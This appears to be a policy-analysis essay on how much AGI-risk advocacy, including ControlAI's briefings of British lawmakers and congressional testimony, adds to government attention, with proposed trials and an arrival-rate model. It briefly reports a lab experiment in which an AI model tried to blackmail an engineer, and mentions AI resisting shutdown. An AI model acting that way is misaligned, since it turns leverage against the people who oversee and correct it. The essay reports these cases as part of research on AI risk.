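At that ratio, about 90% of the voices came from industry. The other 10% would include academics, charities and trade unions as well as anyone warning about AGI, so advocates must have accounted for less than a tenth. Without them, the department's ministers would have heard about AI almost as often, which is good evidence that ministers would notice AI without further advocacy.

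Records of "AI-related" meetings are much weaker evidence about government attention to AGI than about attention to AI in general. A meeting about planning permission for a data centre counts as "AI-related", and so does one about copyright or hospital software. Departments usually publish only a few words on the purpose of each meeting, so it is hard to tell whether anyone mentioned AGI or how they described it. Some of the companies may also have warned about loss of control, so we can't assume they all favoured a race.

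The number of people lobbying ministers is also a poor measure of their influence. The ninth company to ask for cheaper electricity adds less to a minister's knowledge than the first visitor to raise a danger nobody else has mentioned. Ministers also choose most of their visitors, so some of the 530 meetings must have resulted from their interest in AI rather than caused it. Published meeting records leave out much of what matters, including messages, casual conversations and most of the work civil servants do before a minister sees anything.

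The figures cover only ministers. Backbenchers have far less to offer a company, so they may hear from industry less often, and the campaign group ControlAI has concentrated on briefing backbenchers. Without further advocacy, they could therefore pay much less attention to AGI than ministers in the same party.

The evidence from the United States is a set of reported episodes, not a count, but they suggest similar access. White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans for vetting models. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary was due to host conversations with the chief executives of Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir and a co-founder of Anthropic at a G20 summit in September. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the reversal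 in May to the same kind of access. Companies can therefore weaken what officials decide to do about AI as well as bring it to their notice, and without advocates there would be fewer people present to object.

### Why China's leaders pay attention

The fear of a race depends partly on China, since a warning that reached China's government could do harm even if the US government already knew everything in it. China's leaders have treated AI as strategically important for years. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two months earlier, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China.

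Many observers have treated AlphaGo's victories as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. China published its national AI plan two months after AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie. A national plan takes longer than that to write, so the match can at most have added urgency to work already under way. The plan presents AI as a source of economic growth and a focus of international competition. A government could reach that view by watching Google and the American military, without reading any arguments that AI could cause human extinction.

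In April 2023, China's Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, called for attention to developing AGI and preventing its risks, though the Chinese term it used can also mean general-purpose AI. The meeting took place five months after ChatGPT's release and about five weeks after the pause letter, so, as with the newspaper study, it is hard to separate their effects. ChatGPT seems the more likely cause of the interest in development, since Chinese companies were already hurrying to build rivals to it. The international debate may have contributed to the reference to risks, but Chinese regulators had been writing rules for algorithms and synthetic media before the letter appeared.

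Western advocates had contact with Chinese experts, and two prominent Chinese scientists, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. As with the founders of the labs, contact doesn't establish influence, and there is no good public evidence that advocates taught China's leaders to see AGI as a prize. Such evidence would be hard to find even if it existed, because the Politburo publishes short summaries of its meetings rather than transcripts. American policy was probably a clearer signal. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and a government that learns its rival is withholding something has an obvious reason to want it, much as Flerov drew conclusions from the missing physics papers.

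By late 2026, China's leaders were doing more than copying the American race narrative. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Xi Jinping's position with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that September, before a state dinner for Xi to which Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were also invited. Even without outside advocates, then, Xi would have had opportunities to hear about advanced AI from the American government and the companies.

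## Measuring what advocates add: testimony and briefings

There are two ways to estimate how much advocates add to baseline attention. Process tracing follows a single case and checks at each step whether the evidence fits the claim that one event led to the next. It can show how a warning reached an official and how the official understood it, but not how often that happens. Counting the results of many briefings gives a rate, but the rate is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

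### A witness before the House China committee

The June 2025 hearing at which Beall described two AI races suits process tracing because the committee published a full transcript. If his testimony increased attention to superintelligence, we would expect members to have taken up ideas they hadn't expressed before and acted on them later. The evidence would be stronger if they used his words.

The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called the hearing. A week before it took place, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) announced it as an inquiry into the "AI arms race", with Beall, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken as witnesses. It is unclear from the announcement who proposed Beall, but the committee had already framed the subject as a race before he testified.

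Some members had also thought about AGI already. In the House Select Committee on China's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Krishnamoorthi defined AGI and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act before any witness spoke. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Beall later brought up the bunkers and credited Krishnamoorthi. Beall's written statement mentioned the bunkers too, so the two men may have read the same news, or Krishnamoorthi's staff may have seen the statement in advance. Either way, a bill takes longer to prepare than an opening speech, so Beall's testimony probably didn't cause Krishnamoorthi's interest.

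Beall framed the issue differently in his written and spoken testimony. In writing, he compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested that the United States might need a treaty with China. When he spoke, he left out all three points. Instead, he asked for a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, and promised steps to "assure American victory". Perhaps he was short of time, or thought this audience would listen more readily to someone who wanted to win.

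Fourteen members spoke, including the chairman, and four used the terms AGI or superintelligence. The table covers those four and three others who raised related dangers.

| Member | What the member raised | Likely source | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | Rogue AGI, and China's push to dominate AGI | His own opening statement | Both |
| Dunn | A model that tried to blackmail an engineer, and mistakes Congress might make in "the AGI world" | Clark's newsletter | Both |
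| Moulton | An international agreement on the extreme uses of AI | His own newspaper article from two years earlier | Both |
| Johnson | A global crisis if America loses the race | Beall | Race |
| Torres | A race to superintelligence as urgent as the Manhattan Project | Unclear | Race |
| Tokuda | Loss of control by any country, including the United States | Beall | Restraint |
| Moran | AI that does its own research, and where to draw a red line | His own reading, then Beall | Both |

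Beall's influence is clearest on Jill Tokuda and Dusty Johnson, who both referred to his testimony. Tokuda told him that it "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. Beall used the word "existential" in his written statement but not in his spoken one, which suggests that she or her staff had read the written one. She asked about countries losing control of AI, which he had wanted to warn about.

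Johnson drew a different lesson from the same testimony. Beall had said that the world could face a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence. Johnson summarised this as a crisis that would come "if we lose this race". "Okay. I get it. We have got to win," he continued, and asked about data centres. He later asked Clark whether getting safety right would slow America down. Transformer quoted his remark about frightened committee members as evidence that Washington was waking up, but left out the conclusion he drew from it. Fox Business put the trade-off he raised in its headline, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

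Johnson's response is a small example of the attention hazard, and Beall may have made it easier by dropping the line about a race nobody can win. But the committee had announced a hearing on an arms race, so Johnson would probably have demanded winning it anyway, and Beall seems to have added urgency to that demand.

Clark's presence makes it harder to isolate Beall's effect. Clark predicted very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 and described the blackmail experiment, which Anthropic had run on its own model. Krishnamoorthi and Neal Dunn, who had both dealt with Clark before, questioned him about such experiments. If Beall had not testified, the committee would still have heard from someone at a lab that AI might act against its makers. It might not have heard much about superintelligence, a word that Clark didn't use.

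The later record is thin. Nathaniel Moran told Beall that he "absolutely" agreed that AI able to build its own successors was a red line, and thirteen months later he helped introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. However, he had arrived with questions about AI research, and the bill followed the OpenAI hacking incident. Beall appeared before a different group of House members in April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes many of them as openly worried about Anthropic's Mythos, so by then some of their concern came from a capability event rather than from testimony. Some enthusiasm remained too, with Eric Burlison comparing one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asking how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

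The hearing is therefore evidence only that an advocate prompted one legislator to ask about loss of control and gave another a reason to race, when several people in the room were already interested in AGI. We can't tell from one hearing which reaction is more common.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

The campaign group ControlAI has had about three staff meeting British lawmakers, explaining why superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asking them to sign a short public statement. By May 2025 they had met 84 lawmakers, about one in three of whom had signed. A year later they had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

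These later figures come from an evaluation that lgonza co-wrote. It gives a conversion rate of 48.5%, but 160 meetings at that rate would produce only about 78 signatures, 47 fewer than the total. The numbers differ because the rate covers only politicians who didn't support the campaign before their meeting. It leaves out anyone who signed by email, or who signed in person before the meeting started.

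Even 78 may be too high. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them with staff only. If 48.5% of the other 126 led to a signature, briefings produced about 61 signatures when the campaign had just over 100 supporters. On either calculation, roughly two in five signatories were not converted by a briefing.

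Some of these people signed in response to constituents. ControlAI's mailing list has produced more than 10,000 emails to British politicians, which led to five to ten signatures, according to the evaluation. Others seem to have followed their colleagues. García Martínez, who leads the group's work in Parliament, says the number of supporters grew slowly to about ten, then steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing her to other members, who found it easier to sign a statement that people they trusted had signed.

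The conversion rate fits that description. One in three of the first 84 meetings is 28 signatures. If meetings had produced 78 signatures by May 2026, the next 76 meetings added about 50, or roughly two in three. Part of the rise could be an artefact, since a lawmaker who met ControlAI in the spring of 2025 and signed in the autumn would count only in the later figure. The rest could be because the briefings improved, a longer list of names was more persuasive, or the later lawmakers were already inclined to sign.

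García Martínez also names two causes outside the campaign, both of which belong in the baseline. AI was doing more visible harm, especially through sexualized deepfakes, and its rapid progress made the subject feel immediate.

### How fast is fast?

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. The monthly rates below are the evaluation's totals divided by each campaign's length.

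| Campaign | Who signed up | Time taken | Average per month | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 | A statement on extinction risk and binding regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 | A referendum on EU membership |
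| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | Broad environmental principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 1.4 | Open letters against net zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 576 | An online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Not comparable | A pledge about voting |
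| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 0.8 | Membership of all-party groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

ControlAI does well on this measure, but less well if one counts only MPs. Its Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so it recruited about 46 MPs, or 2.9 a month. The People's Pledge recruited more than twice as many each month. Zero Hour, the closest comparison according to the evaluation, recruited 192 MPs, also 2.9 a month.

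The evaluation also calculates that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. The 8.9% figure implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the membership of the two houses at Westminster, but 32 of the 125 signatories are from elsewhere. The 93 at Westminster would be about 6.6%, slightly below the pledge's 6.8%.

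The evaluation counts sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September of that year. Counting from September would lower ControlAI's average from 7.8 signatories a month to about 6.

In ControlAI's favour, its subject was much less familiar than those of Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge could point to a poll in which 61% of the public wanted a referendum. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, and staffers and MPs who saw its draft statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but over 100 people did. This is good evidence that advocates can recruit legislators to a strange-sounding cause, which many people in AI policy would have doubted.

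### What the signatures can't show

A campaign can recruit quickly without adding attention to its issue. The Palestine pledge spread faster than any other campaign on the list because there was a war in Gaza, and ControlAI recruited while AI was constantly in the news. To estimate what ControlAI's briefings added, one would need to know how many of the same lawmakers would have become concerned without them. The evaluation has no group of unbriefed lawmakers from which to estimate this, and comparing one successful campaign with eight others doesn't provide one.

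The lawmakers also chose to take the meeting, and MPs who accepted ControlAI's offer were probably more worried about AI than those who ignored the invitation. The share who would have signed after reading an email is unknown, but if it were a fifth of those who met the group, the briefings would have added about 46 signatures instead of 78.

The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They also chose the comparisons and concluded that ControlAI should get more money. This does not make their figures wrong, and they published so many that outsiders could check the arithmetic.

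It is also unclear how much attention a signature represents. The statement is only four sentences long. It reports that scientists and company leaders have called extinction risk a priority, praises specialized AI, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could sign it to hold the government to that promise and give superintelligence no further attention.

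Even so, the statement asks for restraint, so the 125 people who signed it are unlikely to have responded to the warning by wanting to build superintelligence first. The attention hazard could still arise among the lawmakers who were briefed but didn't sign, about half of the total. ControlAI has published little about what they concluded. Some may have been too busy or disliked signing statements, but the figures don't distinguish them from any who left the meeting thinking that Britain needed its own superintelligence.

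Parliamentary action is better evidence than a signature. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which members raised the threat from superintelligence, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. ControlAI claims in its *2025 Impact report* to have "sparked" both. That is plausible because few other groups were briefing peers on the subject, but peers can also ask for debates for their own reasons.

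The link is strongest for an amendment called NC12, which a cross-party group of MPs proposed adding to the government's cyber security bill on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. It seems unlikely that anyone else would have written that text in the spring of 2026. But any MP may propose an amendment, and the Commons had not considered this one by early May. NC12 shows that advocates changed what some backbenchers did, but not that they changed what the government did.

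ControlAI has had far less access to the government itself. The evaluation finds about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister, compared with at least 530 for industry.

The group is now repeating the method abroad. Andrea (2026), who works for the group, reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026, and that its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Several witnesses, including Andrea, were advocates. The kind of process tracing applied to Beall would suit those hearings well, because far fewer Canadian legislators had discussed superintelligence beforehand.

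### Experiments on lobbying

A randomized trial would deal with most of these problems. Choosing at random which lawmakers get a briefing should make the briefed and unbriefed groups alike on average in everything else, including how worried they already were and how much news they read.

Political scientists have run such trials in American state legislatures, with mixed results. In New Hampshire, supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed a randomly chosen set of representatives. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) found that the emails substantially affected how those representatives voted. Bergan and Richard Cole later studied constituents' calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan, and estimated that being contacted raised a legislator's chance of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points.

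*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, all with null results. A null result means that any effect was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance, not that there was no effect. Still, four null results are a reason to be cautious about a conversion rate measured without a control group.

One possible reason for the difference is that the legislators in Bergan's experiments were hearing from people who could vote for them. If so, ControlAI's email tool should work better than its briefings. The evaluation suggests the reverse, with at most ten signatures attributed to the emails. But the politicians who were briefed had agreed to meet, so they may have been more receptive to begin with than those who were emailed.

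It is also uncertain how far these experiments apply to AGI. State legislators already know roughly what they think about smoking, so a lobbyist has little new to tell them. By contrast, many British parliamentarians were surprised to learn from García Martínez that no engineer programs an AI system to resist shutdown. New information may influence listeners more, but they may also find it easier to dismiss.

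### A trial that advocates could run

ControlAI can't meet every lawmaker at once, so it could choose the order at random. It would invite lawmakers it has never briefed, then randomly assign half of those who accept to meetings in the next few months and the other half to later ones. Researchers would compare the two halves before the second half had their meetings. Everyone who accepted would eventually get a briefing, so the campaign would lose little except control over its schedule.

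The outcome should be something lawmakers do without ControlAI asking, such as mentioning superintelligence or loss of control in a debate or a written question. Coders who don't know which lawmakers were briefed would search the parliamentary record and note whether each speaker wanted to restrain AI development or race ahead with it. The researchers should publish these rules in advance so that nobody can choose a measure afterwards because it gives a flattering result.

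How many lawmakers would this take? Suppose that 3% would raise the issue during the trial without a briefing and 10% would do so after one. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.03 and p₂ is 0.10. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if briefings do nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The answer is about 190 in each group, or 380 altogether.

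| Situation | Rate without a briefing | Rate with a briefing | Lawmakers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the draw has agreed to meet | 3% | 10% | 190 |
| The draw comes before the invitations, and half accept | 3% | 6.5% | 575 |
| Chance assigns whole groups of ten colleagues | 3% | 10% | 275 |
| Briefings put lawmakers off | 3% | 1% | 765 |

The second row shows why ControlAI should randomly assign lawmakers only after they accept a briefing. If it assigned them first and only half came, researchers would still have to compare everyone assigned to a briefing with everyone assigned to wait, and the absences would dilute the measured effect. However, the smaller trial's result would apply only to politicians willing to meet.

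Finding 380 legislators for the trial may take more than one parliament. García Martínez has already briefed about 59 of the 650 MPs, so the Commons could supply all 380 only if nearly two thirds of the rest agreed to meet. Adding peers or Canadian legislators would help. The briefings would also have to go faster. ControlAI's single staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, so three people working at that rate could brief the first 190 in about six months. A much longer trial would be hard to interpret, because the waiting group would hear about superintelligence from somebody else.

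If both groups stayed at 3%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 percentage points in either direction. The trial could rule out the rise to 10% but not a rise to 5%, which might still be large enough to justify the time a meeting takes.

Researchers could run a weaker test now, because Parliament publishes what its members say and ControlAI knows whom it met and when. They could match each briefed MP with an unbriefed colleague of the same party and seniority who had said as much about AI before the briefing, then compare what the two said afterwards. Matching wouldn't remove the difference between MPs who accept meetings and those who don't, but a result close to zero would suggest that the briefings had little effect on what MPs said.

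### When colleagues talk to each other

The trial depends on the waiting group staying uninformed, but ControlAI wants lawmakers to persuade one another. If a briefed MP passes their concern on to a colleague who is still waiting, both may raise the issue, and the comparison will understate the briefing's effect.

One remedy is to randomize groups instead of individuals. Whole committees, regional party groups or devolved legislatures could be randomly assigned to an early or late briefing, so that most friends are briefed at the same time. This requires more lawmakers, because colleagues tend to behave alike and ten of them provide less information than ten strangers. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar its members are. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs 1.45 times as many lawmakers, which gives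 the 275 in the table.

A more informative version would measure the spillover from briefed lawmakers to their colleagues. Researchers would brief no one in some groups and half the members of others. Suppose that 3% of lawmakers in the unbriefed groups raise the issue, compared with 10% of briefed members and 5% of unbriefed members in the half-briefed groups. Comparing members within the half-briefed groups gives an effect of 5 points. Comparing them with the unbriefed groups gives an effect of 7 points for briefed members and 2 points for their unbriefed colleagues. In a group of 20 with ten members briefed, the estimated number of extra lawmakers raising the issue would be 0.5 by the first method and 0.9 by the second.

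### When advocacy backfires

Lawmakers might also turn against the people who brief them. If they responded by staying silent, a trial would struggle to detect it, because a rate of 3% can't fall far. As the table shows, detecting a drop to 1% would take about 765 lawmakers in each group. Researchers would do better to count hostile remarks and calls to race as separate outcomes.

The hostility has been easy to find in the United States. In November 2025, David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by billionaires linked to effective altruism (Fortune, 2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. Sacks took the number of groups as evidence that somebody had manufactured the concern. A movement that grows in order to persuade more officials may therefore also give its opponents more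 to attack.

In September 2026 the government took up the attack. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised the country would stay "AI DOMINANT". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Hegseth accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and, Basu reports, wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

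This looks like the outcome that critics of advocacy feared, in which a warning about AI leads to a promise to dominate it. But campaign groups don't seem to have triggered it. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, says the attacks came just after prominent people in AI, including heads of labs, had called for slower development. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that by 24 September Trump's allies were presenting Dario Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". Amodei's warnings are part of the baseline. Trump had also favoured rapid development from the start, so the attacks may have hardened his position without changing it.

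The safety movement's history made it easier to attack. Scribner explains the quarrel partly by Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI and the ties between effective altruism and Anthropic's early staff and funders. Such funding can make an advocate look like part of a scheme years later, even if it bought only limited influence over a lab.

Choosing different messengers may not solve the problem. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The administration could hardly dismiss them as left-wing academics. But effective altruists had played a part in the origins of Humans First, the group that organized the letter, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some of Trump's allies suspected the group of being "astroturf",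 a front for wealthy donors.

It is too early to tell how much damage the attacks did. Forlini reports concern that they could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. She also suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the attacks began, and cites the September poll in which most Americans saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. One poll can't show growth, but the attacks plainly didn't end the fear, and they introduced many people to effective altruism.

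Britain may be less exposed to this kind of reaction. García Martínez expected her meetings with Conservative politicians to feel very different from those with Labour politicians, but found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than party. A trial in Britain could therefore miss a danger that is serious in Washington.

A trial in Washington could also miss the backlash, and might even make it look like a success. Suppose a campaign briefs 200 of the 535 members of Congress, at a time when 30% of all members favour restraint. Support rises to 37% among those it briefs, a gain of 14 members. But the campaign becomes notorious, and support falls to 25% among the other 335, a loss of about 17. Congress as a whole now has about three fewer members who favour restraining AI. The trial's estimate would still be that briefings raise support by 12 points, because the backlash lowered support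 in the comparison group. Only a comparison with a legislature the campaign hadn't affected could reveal the loss, and the Department of War's posts could reach every American legislature.

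## A worked estimate for three kinds of government audience

An arrival model, which statisticians use for events that happen after an uncertain wait, can turn this evidence into rough numbers. Suppose an audience doesn't yet treat AGI as strategically important. Capability events, labs and rival states would change its mind at a yearly rate b, and advocates would do so at a yearly rate a. A rate of 0.1 means slightly less than a 10% chance each year and an average wait of ten years. If the rates stay constant and the causes are independent, the average wait is 1/b years without advocacy and 1/(a + b) years with it. Advocacy therefore brings attention forward by

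1/b − 1/(a + b) years

Suppose a is 0.2, so advocates working alone would need five years on average. They would then shorten the average wait by about 6.7 years if b is 0.1 (from ten years to about 3.3), but by only two months if b is 1 (from twelve months to ten).

The advocates are equally persuasive in both cases, but in the second the audience would soon have noticed anyway. The advocates are also less likely to get its attention first there. Their chance of doing so is a/(a + b), which is two thirds in the first case and one sixth in the second.

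This is how advocacy can have had a large influence in the past but a small one now. When DeepMind's founders were looking for money in 2010, few people were telling investors about AGI, so b may have been low and an introduction from Yudkowsky could have saved years. Officials now hear about AGI from the labs and the news, so the same effort may save only weeks. Nobody has measured b for 2010, so the arithmetic shows only that the two beliefs are consistent.

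### Inputs for the three audiences

For a government, "arrival" here means the first costly step that officials justify by citing what advanced AI could do. For a backbench legislator, it means their first public call for action on AGI or loss of control.

The US executive already meets this definition. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and that he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. A week later he signed an order making the change, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. The new name is weak evidence of attention to AGI because it covers all AI, and it will make later searches of federal documents for "superintelligence" unreliable as a measure of attention. The task force under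 Jay Clayton is better evidence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its members.

For the present administration, then, the gain from further advocacy is zero. The figures for the executive in the table below apply to officials who replace the current ones and have to start afresh. The best guide to their baseline is how long Trump's own staff took to start planning checks on new models, which Axios puts at 15 months. That suggests a combined rate of about 0.8 a year, most of it probably from b. But a single wait is very weak evidence, statistically compatible with any rate from about 0.02 to 3 a year.

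There is more evidence for backbenchers. ControlAI recruited 93 of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses at Westminster in 16 months, or about 5% a year. The high estimate of *a* attributes all 93 to the campaign. The middle estimate counts only the three in five who seem to have signed because of a briefing, and the low estimate also allows for people who would have come to the same view without the campaign.

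No one has counted how many British lawmakers became concerned without a briefing, so b has to come from the US Congress. If five members had discussed AGI or loss of control by early 2023 and 40 had by mid-2026, about 2% of Congress began discussing them each year. Advocates were active throughout, so the true baseline might be lower.

On the Tuesday of the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, posted that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action by Friday. If "dozens" means 36, that is nearly 7% of Congress in three days, though some of them had spoken up before. One such week a year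 would raise b from 0.02 to about 0.09, so the middle estimate is 0.1.

The estimate is hardest for governments without a frontier lab. Andrea (2026), in the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, says ControlAI often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks from superintelligence. In Canada and Germany, with one staff member in each country, the group increased the number of lawmakers it had briefed from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. This suggests a low b and plenty of room for a, but briefing lawmakers isn't the same as persuading a government to commit money.

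These governments also have sources that don't depend on campaign groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including Chile, Kenya and Mexico. The panel gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy, but a government that nominates someone to it has at least one official who knows the subject exists. Every figure for this audience is still an assumption.

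In the table, the low case uses a low value of a and a high value of b, which gives the smallest estimate of advocacy's influence, and the high case does the reverse.

| Audience | Case | a | b | Average gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive (new officials) | Low | 0.02, assumed | 3, assumed | 1 day | 1 day |
| | Middle | 0.05, assumed | 0.75, inferred | 1 month | 27 days |
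| | High | 0.2, assumed | 0.4, assumed | 10 months | 7 months |
| Backbench legislators | Low | 0.02, assumed | 0.4, assumed | 6 weeks | 26 days |
| | Middle | 0.03, inferred | 0.1, inferred | 2.3 years | 3 months |
| | High | 0.05, measured | 0.02, inferred | 36 years | 6.5 months |
| Government with no frontier lab | Low | 0.05, assumed | 0.6, assumed | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| | Middle | 0.1, assumed | 0.25, assumed | 14 months | 6 months |
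| | High | 0.2, assumed | 0.1, assumed | 6.7 years | 16 months |

The 36 years in the backbench row is arithmetically correct and practically useless. It means that the average legislator would come round in 2040 rather than 2076, which is little help if AGI arrives in 2030. The last column therefore counts only the extra attention that falls within a fixed period of T years, here five:

(1 − e^(−bT)) / b − (1 − e^(−(a+b)T)) / (a + b)

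The ranges in the table overlap, so they don't support a confident ranking of the audiences. In the middle cases, advocacy gains about a month with a new American administration, three months with each backbencher, and six months with a government that has no lab. The six-month figure has the least evidence behind it.

### When more attention does net harm

So far the calculation has treated all attention as equal. Suppose that a share q of the added attention takes a race framing and does harm H per month, while the rest takes a restraint framing and does good B per month. Advocacy then does net harm through this channel only when

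qH > (1 − q)B

which is the same as q > B / (H + B). If a month of racing does as much harm as a month of restraint does good, the break-even q is 50%. If it does three times as much harm, the break-even q is 25%. The number of months gained doesn't appear in the condition. It determines how much good or harm advocacy does, but not which of the two.

Seven of the 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously in January spoke mainly about beating China, which gives a q of 33%. Other readings of the list give between 24% and 43%. So q is below the first break-even point and, on most readings, above the second. At a q of 33%, advocacy would do net harm only if the harm from racing were at least twice the good from restraint.

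ControlAI's figures are more encouraging. Of every 100 lawmakers who hadn't supported the campaign before their briefing, about 48 signed a statement asking for restraint. For q to reach 25%, another 16, nearly a third of those who didn't sign, would have to leave the meeting wanting to race. For q to reach 50%, almost all of the non-signers would have to. It would be strange if that many had gone unnoticed, but nobody has asked the non-signers whether the briefing made them want to race.

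The reaction to Coxon's warning suggests that q depends heavily on who is listening. Most of the members who called for action were Democrats without the power to bring a bill to a vote. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence along with their ban, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. But Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", and said companies worried about AI could slow themselves down. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes the Republican senator Thom Tillis, who used a comparison popular with supporters of the AI race to argue for restraint. He wanted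 the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself.

British politicians divided in a similar way that month. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The government replied that the bill wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A government can decline a ban without racing, so we can't infer q for British ministers from this reply, but former ministers' support for a ban is a poor guide to what ministers do in office.

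For the US executive, a q of 70% seems a fair assumption, since Clayton's task force is supposed to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". At 70%, extra attention does net harm whenever racing does more than 0.43 times as much harm as restraint does good. An advocate who briefs a new administration only on how powerful AGI will be can therefore expect to do net harm, though only a month's worth in the middle case. A month of racing by the White House may well matter more than a year of speeches by a backbencher, so H and B can't be compared across audiences without weighting for power.

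A government with no lab can do less harm, but it could still subsidize data centres for someone else's model or decide it needs its own lab.

The condition covers only early attention. It leaves out persuading officials who already take AGI seriously to change their minds about what to do, which may be most of what advocates can still achieve in Washington.

### Which input matters most

For backbenchers, the net result within five years is the months gained multiplied by (1 − q) − qH/B. With the middle inputs, a q of one third, and H equal to B, the result is 1.0, so advocacy is worth one extra month of restraint-minded attention from each legislator. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the rest at their middle values.

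| Input | Values tried | Basis for the range | Net result (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that takes a race framing, q | 60% to 5% | Assumed | −0.6 to 2.8 |
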